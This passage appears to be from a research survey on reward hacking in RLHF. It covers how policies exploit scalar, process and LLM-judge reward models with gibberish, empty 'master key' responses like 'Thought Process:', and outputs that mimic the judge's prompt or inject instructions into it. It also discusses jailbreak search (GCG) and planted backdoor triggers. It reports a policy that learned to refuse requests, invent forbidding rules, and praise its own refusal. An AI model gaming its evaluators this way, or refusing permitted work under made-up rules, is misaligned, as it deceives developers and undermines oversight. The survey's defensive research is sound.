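They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Tamber and colleagues had attacked the same family with token swaps. For comparison, GPT-5 answered each test prompt once. The table gives average scores and how often a text outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

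| Text | Llama-based Skywork model | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based Skywork model | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, other model's numbering | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The successful responses are mostly repeated scraps of computer code and fragments of several languages. Their high scores came from reinforcement learning. Strangeness alone doesn't explain them, since random tokens get low scores. Shuffling the vocabulary doesn't either, since before training, text from the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model and beat GPT-5's answer only about 1% of the time.

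The high scores also depended on the length of the response. In the test with the other model's numbering, the first 1,792 tokens averaged only about +7, while the full 2,048 averaged over +30. This may be because training scored only complete responses, so the policy wasn't trained to make shorter versions score well.

TOMPA shows that such texts exist and that an attacker can find them from scores alone, but not that ordinary RLHF would reach them. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, and the scrambling let the policy explore text that an ordinary policy would almost never try.

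A rough calculation suggests that the KL penalty could outweigh the gibberish's higher reward. Suppose an ordinary policy gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish response a probability of one in 10,000. A policy that learned to write that response every time would have a KL divergence of about 18,900 from the ordinary one. With λ = 0.01, the penalty would be 189 points, far more than the gibberish's 26-point lead over GPT-5's answers. The real penalty could be much lower, because repeated text is easy to predict after the first few repeats.

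### Models that score each step of reasoning

Gibberish is easy for a person to spot, but fluent, wrong reasoning is harder to notice. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that such reasoning gets high scores from some process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the finished response.

The models come from two families and give scores from 0 to 1. Skywork's models estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and the reward is their estimate after the last step. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, and the reward is the lowest score given to any step.

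Tiwari and colleagues first edited solutions. Rewording them changed the average reward by no more than 0.04, and a good reward model should be similarly insensitive to wording. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's reward by 0.78 but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. Pairing solutions with the wrong question lowered the reward by only 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. The researchers describe Skywork as better at catching these mismatches, but Qwen's reward fell more on average, which suggests the opposite.

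They then optimised 100 tokens to raise the scores of wrong solutions. On eight solutions not used for the optimisation, the tokens raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model's average reward from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's reward rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell slightly.

Qwen's resistance to this attack did not carry over to training. The researchers used only the process reward to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. With Qwen as the reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematics, so there is no wrong step for the reward model to penalise. Policies trained with LLM judges can collapse in a similar way.

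With the smaller Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model was rewarding by rewording the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The policy had probably learned phrases that the reward model favours, because rewording ordinary solutions had hardly changed their rewards in an earlier test, though that test used the larger Skywork model. The other 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either, because so few of the answers were right.

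The choice of AIME problems made failure more likely because a model this small rarely solves them, so training had few good examples to reinforce. The experiment shows that these reward models can give very high scores to wrong or empty answers, but not what would happen on problems that the policy can already solve some of the time.

### Does a reward model need to be robust?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. Some think a reward model must withstand strong optimisation, because a more capable policy will be better at finding its mistakes. Others argue that the reward model is only a training tool, so it doesn't matter if strange inputs can fool it, as long as the policy developers deploy behaves well.

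On the second view, fresh human feedback corrects these errors during training. The policy finds an error, people mark the resulting responses as bad, and developers update the reward model before training continues. Errors then make training less efficient, because developers need more human labels, but not dangerous. Failures like TOMPA's gibberish or the one-sentence solutions would also be obvious, and companies have a strong commercial reason to fix them. RLHF has already produced chatbots much more useful than the models they started from, despite imperfect reward models.

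Advocates of robust reward models doubt that human feedback can correct errors fast enough. So far, RLHF has mostly drawn out abilities the model already had from earlier training. Teaching a model to outperform every human may take far more training steps, and collecting human labels throughout would be slow and expensive. A policy that can plan might also work out how to exploit the reward model without trial and error, and its first attempt could do harm before anyone corrects the reward model.

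They also worry that if training rewards deception even briefly, later corrections might teach the policy to deceive more skilfully instead of removing the deception. One proposed safeguard is to return the policy to its last good checkpoint whenever people find that it has exploited the reward model, then correct the reward model and train again. The policy then does not keep habits that it learned from bad rewards. The extra time and labels this takes would also be a measure of how serious the reward model's weaknesses are.

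Gao and colleagues calculated how much repeated feedback might help. If developers split training into k equal stages and replace the reward model at each one, their formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the gain from fresh feedback is βd log k. They did not test this, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. Taken literally, ten stages would let the policy move ten times as far before quality peaked, and the peak would be ten times as high. This can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short.

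There is little direct evidence on whether stronger policies exploit reward models more. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This counts against the idea that larger policies always find errors faster. But they compared only two sizes, and they note that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

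Relying on feedback is easiest to justify when people can recognise a bad response. The reward model only has to be right about the texts that the policy is likely to produce before the next update. But if the people giving feedback can't tell a persuasive wrong answer from a right one, new labels will repeat the error. A more robust reward model wouldn't fix this, because it would learn from the same labels.

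### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

A KL penalty is simple and takes little compute, but it restrains good changes as well as bad ones. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored no higher than policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

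In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) also used a gold model to measure true quality when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarise Reddit posts. With λ = 0.001, quality collapsed. With λ = 0.01, it peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell. The final policy beat human-written summaries 21% of the time, only slightly more than the 16% before training.

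A developer could in principle stop optimising when true quality peaks, but finding that point requires a measure of true quality, because the proxy's score keeps rising past it.

### Combining several reward models

Another option is to average the scores of several reward models, so that one model's mistake has less influence. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on best-of-n selection of summaries. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

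Ensembles did not prevent errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. In a separate test that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

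The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains this pattern. Averaging models reduces their independent errors in proportion to the square root of the number of models, so using four times as many halves these errors. Adding models does not remove the errors they share. Pretraining each model separately makes the errors more independent but costs much more, and models trained on the same preferences can still learn the same errors.

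### Discounting updates that could easily go the other way

Ono and colleagues propose a method that needs only one reward model. Like Tamber and colleagues, they have the policy generate a group of responses to each prompt and calculate each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A small error in the reward can therefore do a lot of damage if it changes the advantage's sign.

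The method estimates how easily that could happen. The last layer of a scalar reward model multiplies a list of features, numbers that describe the response, by a list of weights and adds up the results. The smallest change in the weights that could flip the sign is

Δ = |advantage| / distance between the response's features and the group's average features

The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the amount of error to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a response's features are a distance of 2 from the average. An advantage of 0.5 gives Δ = 0.25, and the method keeps 60% of the update. An advantage of 0.1 gives Δ = 0.05, and the multiplier is −1, which reverses the update. The method therefore reverses the updates from the most doubtful responses, although Ono and colleagues mostly describe it as reducing the weight of doubtful responses.

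The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with an ensemble of three smaller reward models. It shows how often each policy beat a human-written reference response, according to the gold model. The gold model for the 1- and 1.5-billion-parameter policies is different from the one for the larger policies, so the rows aren't all comparable.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Advantage sign method |
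|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

Ordinary training left both policies worse than before on the instruction-following task. The new method avoided this and had the highest win rate in five of the six tests, even when compared with two other methods not shown here. One of those two had the highest win rate in the remaining test, at 78.3%. The new method's advantage over ordinary training was largest for the smallest policy, but for Qwen2.5 3B on summaries it was within the normal variation between runs. The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on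 all four summary tests, perhaps because its members were smaller.

The method still needs a KL penalty. With λ = 0.001, quality collapsed as it did in ordinary training. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method they compared, which would be harder for a developer relying on expensive human judgements.

The method can also miss large errors, because it looks for responses whose advantage is small enough to flip. A response that the reward model greatly overrates can therefore look reliable. TOMPA's best gibberish scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers on average. The method would leave the update almost unchanged unless the gibberish's features were also extremely far from those of the other responses.

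## LLM judges as reward models, and the empty answers they accept

Many LLM judges accept responses that contain no answer at all, even when the judge's prompt includes the correct answer. Such judges ought to be much harder to fool than a scalar reward model, since they only have to check whether the response gives the same answer.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

This kind of judge receives a question, a reference answer known to be correct, and the policy's response. Suppose the question is "What is the area of a room 3 metres by 4?", the reference is "12 square metres", and the response ends with "so the area is 12 m²". The judge's instructions are to compare the final answer with the reference and output only YES or NO. Software turns YES into a reward of 1 and NO into 0.

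Ordinary programs can compare answers too, but they reject many correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs for checking mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs also rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. A program may not recognise, for example, that 3 hours is the same as 180 minutes. When Huang and colleagues had a small LLM judge recheck the rejected answers during training, the policy's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

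### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the weakness when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply, despite a KL penalty with λ = 0.01.

They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, the entire response was "Thought Process:", and nearly all the others were promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

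### Ten responses that answer nothing

Zhao and colleagues tested ten near-empty responses, which they call "master keys", to find out how common the problem was. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were opening phrases, including the word "Solution" in four languages. They tried these on 18,000 questions from five benchmarks: school arithmetic, harder school mathematics, competition mathematics, and two collections covering many subjects.

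None of the ten responses answers any question, so every YES is a false positive. The table shows each judge's average false positive rate across all responses and benchmarks, and its highest rate for a single response on a single benchmark.

| Judge | Type | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | general | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | general | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | general | 66.8% | 90.9% |
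| GPT-4o | general | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | specialised | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | general | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | general | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | specialised | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | general | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | specialised | 1.1% | 11.5% |

On the same data, Claude 4 accepted less than a sixth as many empty responses as Llama 3 70B, and GPT-o1 accepted less than a thirteenth as many. Claude 4 accepted empty responses more often on competition problems (28%) than on school arithmetic (5%), while GPT-o1 accepted them more often on school arithmetic (18%) than on competition problems (0.4%).

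The highest acceptance rate shows the danger in training better than the average does, because one response that works is enough for a policy to exploit. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten responses almost every time, but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the competition problems.

Blocking the ten phrases would not help much. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones with embeddings similar to those of the ten phrases, and tried six of them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o marked these six as correct answers to 26% of the arithmetic questions on average, and marked the most effective one as correct on half.

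The rates also depend on how researchers set up the judge. Omni-Judge accepted 14% of the empty responses in this test, but a later study that used the same ten responses measured less than 0.4%. The two studies may have used different prompts or read the verdict differently. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared 15 attacks and eight defences on several kinds of judge and found that no model family was consistently robust. A review by Al Masoud and colleagues reports that changing only the prompt template in that study shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

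### Solving the problem instead of marking it

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses, but its judgments agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more than chance would predict (0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend mid-sized judges. That advice is based on one model family, though, and Llama 3 8B did almost as badly as Llama 3 70B.

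Their tentative explanation for the large models is that the judge solves the problem itself and then compares the reference with its own solution instead of the response. They saw Claude 4 do this occasionally. To stop the judge from solving the problem, they removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate then fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 54% to zero on competition problems, but only from 62% to 50% on one of the general collections.

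These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of the empty responses to competition problems, and a model that small could solve few of those problems. Perhaps the judge treats a question shown with its correct answer as a solved problem, regardless of who solved it. Removing the question would prevent that mistake too.

Leaving out the question takes no extra work and seems sensible for mathematics. But for open-ended questions, a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Zhao and colleagues measured only false positives in this test, so we don't know how many correct answers the judge would start to reject.

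### Reasoning and voting help some judges and harm others

Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, repeated this five times for each response, and took the majority verdict. The table shows false positive rates before and after this change.

| Judge | All five benchmarks | School arithmetic | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 40% | 13% → 88% | 4% → 4% |
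| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% → 51% | 88% → 96% | 54% → 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% → 41% | 79% → 78% | 82% → 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% → 69% | 83% → 97% | 89% → 57% |

Three of the four judges improved overall, but on school arithmetic three got worse and the fourth hardly changed. This somewhat supports the idea that judges solve the problem themselves. A judge told to reason about an easy problem can work out the right answer, match it to the reference, and output YES. On a competition problem it's more likely to get stuck.

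The experiment combined reasoning with voting, so it can't separate their effects. Voting makes a judge's usual verdict more common, whether or not that verdict is right. With five independent verdicts, taking the majority lowers a 30% chance of accepting an empty response to 16%, but raises a 70% chance to 84%.

Huang and colleagues found that judges trained to output a verdict directly resisted empty and garbled responses better than judges that wrote out their reasoning first. In a training run with one of the direct judges, the policy did not learn to exploit it. The judges' training on examples of right and wrong answers is a more likely cause of this resistance than their short verdicts, because the general models in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered with just YES or NO and were still fooled.

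### Training a judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to train the judge on responses that open like a solution but never give one. They started with an existing set of 160,000 cases, each with a question, a reference, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini writes that to solve the problem we need to find the median of the donations. They labelled all 20,000 as wrong, checked that none matched the ten test responses, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 cases.

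The resulting judges, called Master-RM, almost never accepted any of the ten responses. The average false positive rate was 0.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.8% for the 32-billion version.

Most of this improvement came from the original training data, though. The same 7-billion-parameter model had a rate of 12.6% before any training as a judge, and Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had trained on the 160,000 cases alone, had a rate of 1.1%. The truncated answers made more difference to the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did little harm to ordinary judging. Agreement with human markers was 0.90, against 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, and accuracy was slightly lower on one public test of judges and slightly higher on a harder one.

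Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested whether Master-RM also rejects strings not chosen by hand. They used general models to predict how a solution might begin, collected likely strings of up to seven tokens, and kept those that made a judge output YES. They then tested six general judges on four benchmarks, counting a problem as vulnerable if at least one string in the collection worked. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, more than 90% of problems were vulnerable. This way of counting favors the attack, because a collection could contain hundreds of strings. A typical single string worked on about 30% of problems.

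At least one string worked on Master-RM for 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the benchmark. This rate is much lower than for the general judges, but the original ten responses had suggested it would be almost zero. Many judges were harder to fool when Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of a complete wrong solution instead of using them as the whole response. In that test, none of the strings worked on Master-RM, and the average false positive rate was 23% or less for the Qwen and Gemma judges and 58% for Omni-Judge.

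### Judges from 2026

Most of these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones lack many of their weaknesses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 worthless responses on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and the single word "True" on 0.4%, and it rejected the other 12 responses every time.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of problems but a lone curly bracket on 84.7%. A developer who tested it only with the opening phrases from 2025 would have thought it safe. Both models come from one company, and the test covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so the results may not hold for other judges or subjects.

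### Which weakness a policy finds

A judge's mistake affects training only if the policy finds it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge with 1.5 billion parameters and made it more accurate. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that a checking program had missed, up from 49%. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge and not the original, even though the original also failed many tests with worthless responses.

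Lyu and colleagues explain such cases with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false positive rate for the pattern

In their runs, the judge scored 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time produces about 2.3 false rewards per step. One that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 40% of the time produces about 4.1, so the model should learn the second pattern first.

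They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure took over first in all 12, while the pattern with the highest false positive rate came first in only six. Sometimes a different pattern took over later, usually one the judge accepted more often.

The formula also fits Huang and colleagues' two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted a curly bracket as an answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, because Huang and colleagues also added the question to the prompt for their trained judges, which Zhao and colleagues had found makes a judge easier to fool.

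All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This value is 1.9 on a hard problem where the judge accepts 20% of responses, and 0.7 on an easy one where it accepts 65%. An accepted empty response therefore has nearly three times as much influence on the hard problem as on the easy one.

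The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. The original policy almost never wrote worthless responses of these kinds (19 out of 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of them. These responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. In six later runs they made up less than 4%, and exposure still predicted the first pattern in all six.

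Other policies have also found such responses without help, as Zhao and colleagues' policy did. Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In five of ten runs on mathematics problems, the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the 8,000 responses. Across these runs and ten more on school arithmetic, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty. After Li and colleagues trained the judge to reject their collection of strings, none of the runs collapsed in this way. A 7-billion-parameter policy also exploited the original judge less, with 96 to 191 wrongly accepted responses in each of three runs, probably because it could earn more rewards by solving problems.

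Li and colleagues' results for General-Verifier show that a judge can do well when tested on a list of strings and still fail as a reward model. In their tests, it accepted strings from the collection on less than 4% of problems, which made it one of the most robust judges. But when they used it for training, all five runs collapsed. The policy wrote solutions that broke off before giving an answer, and the judge made up the missing answer and approved it.

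### Responses written for the judge

An empty response contains no information for the judge. Other responses imitate the judge's prompt or contain instructions for the judge, much like those hidden in documents for LLM rankers.

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text. They built it one word at a time, always adding the English word that most increased the average score from a small Flan-T5 model. Four words raised the average score of summaries from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5. Phrases built this way also raised scores from other models, including GPT-3.5, although they worked better on chatbot dialogue than on summaries.

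They suggested detecting the phrases by their perplexity, but this had limited success. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, the best F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.82, compared with 0.67 for flagging every text.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "model" that gave the same output to every question. An output that only praised itself won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The researchers then wrote one that copied the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the real comparison seemed to have ended and a fake one between two blank answers seemed to have begun. After some automatic refinement, this output had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular chatbot benchmark. No genuine model with a verified result had scored above 57.5%.

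Attackers can also optimise an injected instruction. Al Masoud and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver, which uses gradients to build a sequence that makes the judge pick the attacker's response. It succeeded 89% to 99% of the time, and filters based on perplexity missed at least 70% of the attacks. In another study they cover, injections succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on average against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A committee of seven different models reduced the success rate to between 10% and 19%.

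A policy can learn this kind of writing without an attacker. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. They then used these judges to train policies on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer, and checked the policies with gpt-oss-120b. With judges that gave a score directly, the policy's reward approached the maximum while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned first, both the reward and the gpt-oss-120b score rose.

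The rise came from another form of reward hacking. One policy had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. The larger model gave these responses high scores, and rewriting its instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. So a stronger judge is not always a safe check on a weaker one, because both may give the same text an undeservedly high score.

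### Scoring one response or comparing two

Raina and colleagues found that LLM judges were much less vulnerable to their attack when comparing two texts than when scoring one. In comparisons, their four-word phrases raised the average chance of winning only from 50% to between 51% and 57%. When a judge scores one text, a phrase only has to raise the score. In a comparison, it has to make the judge prefer the attacked text over the other one, whether the attacked text comes first or second. An empty response is at a similar disadvantage in a comparison, because the judge also sees a real answer.

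Gros and Gleave's experiments, described earlier, also support this. Attacks on GPT-5.4 worked far more often when it marked mathematics answers than when it compared two chatbot answers, but the tasks were different, so the format may not be the only reason.

The advantage disappears when a response can change how the judge reads its competitor. Zheng and colleagues' constant output worked whether it appeared first or second because it contained a fake comparison that replaced both answers. It also worked on a benchmark that rates one response at a time, scoring 9.55 out of 10.

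Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a pairwise judge. They tested the policy on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests. A similar policy trained with a judge that scored single responses reached 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on difficult requests. The pairwise policy had learned to add requirements that the user never made, and GPT-4.1 then marked the other answer down for not meeting them.

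Pairwise judging may also protect less in training than in a benchmark. A benchmark compares each response with a decent answer from another model, but in training, Liu and colleagues compared each response with the policy's other attempts at the same request. If most of those are poor, a manipulative response has little competition. Pairwise training also took about six times as long on the same hardware, which gives developers a reason to score responses one at a time.

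## What scoring models and chat models share under attack

Chat models and scoring models usually start from the same pretrained network. A developer trains one copy to hold conversations and another to give scores. An LLM judge or ranker doesn't need its own copy because it is a chat model with a different prompt. Some weaknesses come from this shared origin, while others depend on what each model outputs.

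### What a reward model inherits

Reward models inherit some preferences from the networks they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on two open model families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. In earlier work, they had asked reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study found a similar split in the word probabilities of Gemma and Llama before they were trained as reward models.

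*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reward models slightly favour text written by the chat model they were built on. They could also inherit that model's vulnerabilities to attack, but neither study tested this.

### The same search with a different target

Researchers attack both kinds of model with nearly the same algorithm. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which finds a string of tokens that jailbreaks a chat model when added to a harmful request. Like HotFlip, GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, and Tamber and colleagues treat the two as one family.

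HotFlip raises a text's score, while GCG raises the probability that a chat model's reply starts by agreeing to the request, because a reply that starts this way usually goes on to fulfil it. Both methods can also optimise one string to work on many inputs. GCG was used to optimise a single suffix over 25 harmful requests, much as Zhong and colleagues optimised one passage over many search queries.

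An attack on a scoring model is more direct than one on a chat model, because the search raises the same score that decides the ranking. On a chat model, the search raises the probability of a reply that starts by agreeing, which is only a stand-in for a harmful answer. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that many prompts that made a chosen harmful answer very likely on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, still failed to jailbreak it.

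### The reward implied by a chat model

Xie and colleagues proposed a different measure, which connects jailbreaks to reward models mathematically. They start from the result described earlier for training with a KL penalty: the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ). A developer normally knows the reward and wants the policy. But anyone who can get probabilities from both the chat model and its reference model, which is the model before alignment training, can solve the formula for the reward instead:

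implied reward = λ × log(chat model's probability / reference model's probability) + C

The constant C is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out when we compare two such responses. Xie and colleagues define the reward gap as the implied reward of a harmless response, such as a refusal, minus that of a harmful one. When the gap is negative, the harmful response has the higher implied reward. Tamber and colleagues count an attack on a reward model as successful when it produces the same kind of ordering error.

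The table works through three invented cases with λ = 1. Real probabilities for whole answers would be far smaller.

| Prompt | Refusal, before → after training | Harmful answer, before → after training | Implied rewards (refusal, harmful) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% → 60% | 1% → 0.01% | 3.4, −4.6 | 8.0 |
| Jailbreak A | 1% → 2% | 5% → 20% | 0.7, 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Jailbreak B | 0.1% → 1% | 20% → 10% | 2.3, −0.7 | 3.0 |

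On the plain request, training made the refusal 30 times more likely and the harmful answer 100 times less likely, so the gap is large. On jailbreak A, training increased the harmful answer's probability more than the refusal's, so the gap is negative. On jailbreak B, training made the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, so the gap is positive, but the harmful answer is still ten times as likely as the refusal.

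A jailbreak can therefore succeed without a negative gap, and this seems to have happened when Xie and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat. The gap stayed positive on every test prompt, but 4.8% of single attempts succeeded. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of these replies may have been harmless.

Using the gap to tell a prompt that worked from one that failed gave the right answer 97% of the time on Vicuna-13B. Using the probability of the chosen harmful answer was right 82% of the time.

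### A test with planted triggers

Xie and colleagues also tested the gap on five chat models, each with a different secret trigger that other researchers had planted by tampering with its preference data. When a user adds a model's trigger to a harmful request, the model complies.

The implied reward ranked the harmful answer above the harmless one on about 99% of prompts with the right trigger, about 40% with the other models' triggers, and about 20% with no trigger.

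The 20% is more informative than the 99%. The harmful answers in this test were the model's own replies to prompts with the trigger, so they were bound to be likely whenever the trigger was present. The harmless answers were its own replies to the prompts without the trigger, yet on one in five of those prompts the implied reward was higher for the harmful answer.

One possible reason is that the formula uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its implied reward is 6.9, twice that of the refusal in the first row of the table, even though the model will still almost never give that answer. Christian and colleagues had this problem when they applied the same formula to one-word answers, and corrected for it by multiplying each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

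The derivation also assumes that training reached the exact optimum for a single reward. Real chat models go through several training stages with different data and goals, and probably none of these stages reaches its optimum. The formula can be applied to any two models, even if neither was trained from the other using a reward. Christian and colleagues used it to calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, although nobody made Llama from Gemma.

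The implied reward therefore describes how a chat model differs from its reference model. A negative gap doesn't show that the developer's actual reward model made the same mistake. That reward model might have ranked the refusal first on the same prompt, but the policy couldn't learn from that ranking if no similar prompt came up in training.

### Do reward models prefer harmful answers to jailbreak requests?

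A direct test would give a reward model a jailbreak prompt and two responses, a refusal and a harmful answer, and check which response scores higher. The best-known safety tests for reward models are similar but use undisguised requests.

The safety part of RewardBench 2 has 450 prompts, each with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. Leading reward models and judges score between 88% and 97%. The prompts come from a collection of requests that a chat model should not simply carry out. Malik and colleagues used simple jailbreaks only to obtain some of the wrong responses, because most recent models refused to write them. The high scores show that reward models usually recognise a harmful response to a plain request.

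Two earlier tests have the same limitation. The safety part of *RewardBench* (2024) pairs refusals with dangerous or offensive text. *RM-Bench* (2024) took its harmful answers from a chat model without safety training. It also added harmless requests that sound alarming, for which refusing is the wrong answer.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) used jailbreak prompts with a judge called Jev instead of a reward model. Jev judged whether replies from Phi-4-mini, a small chat model, complied with a harmful request. It scored a reply that complied above one that didn't 96% to 99% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The results were almost the same whether Jev was given the jailbreak prompt or only the plain request.

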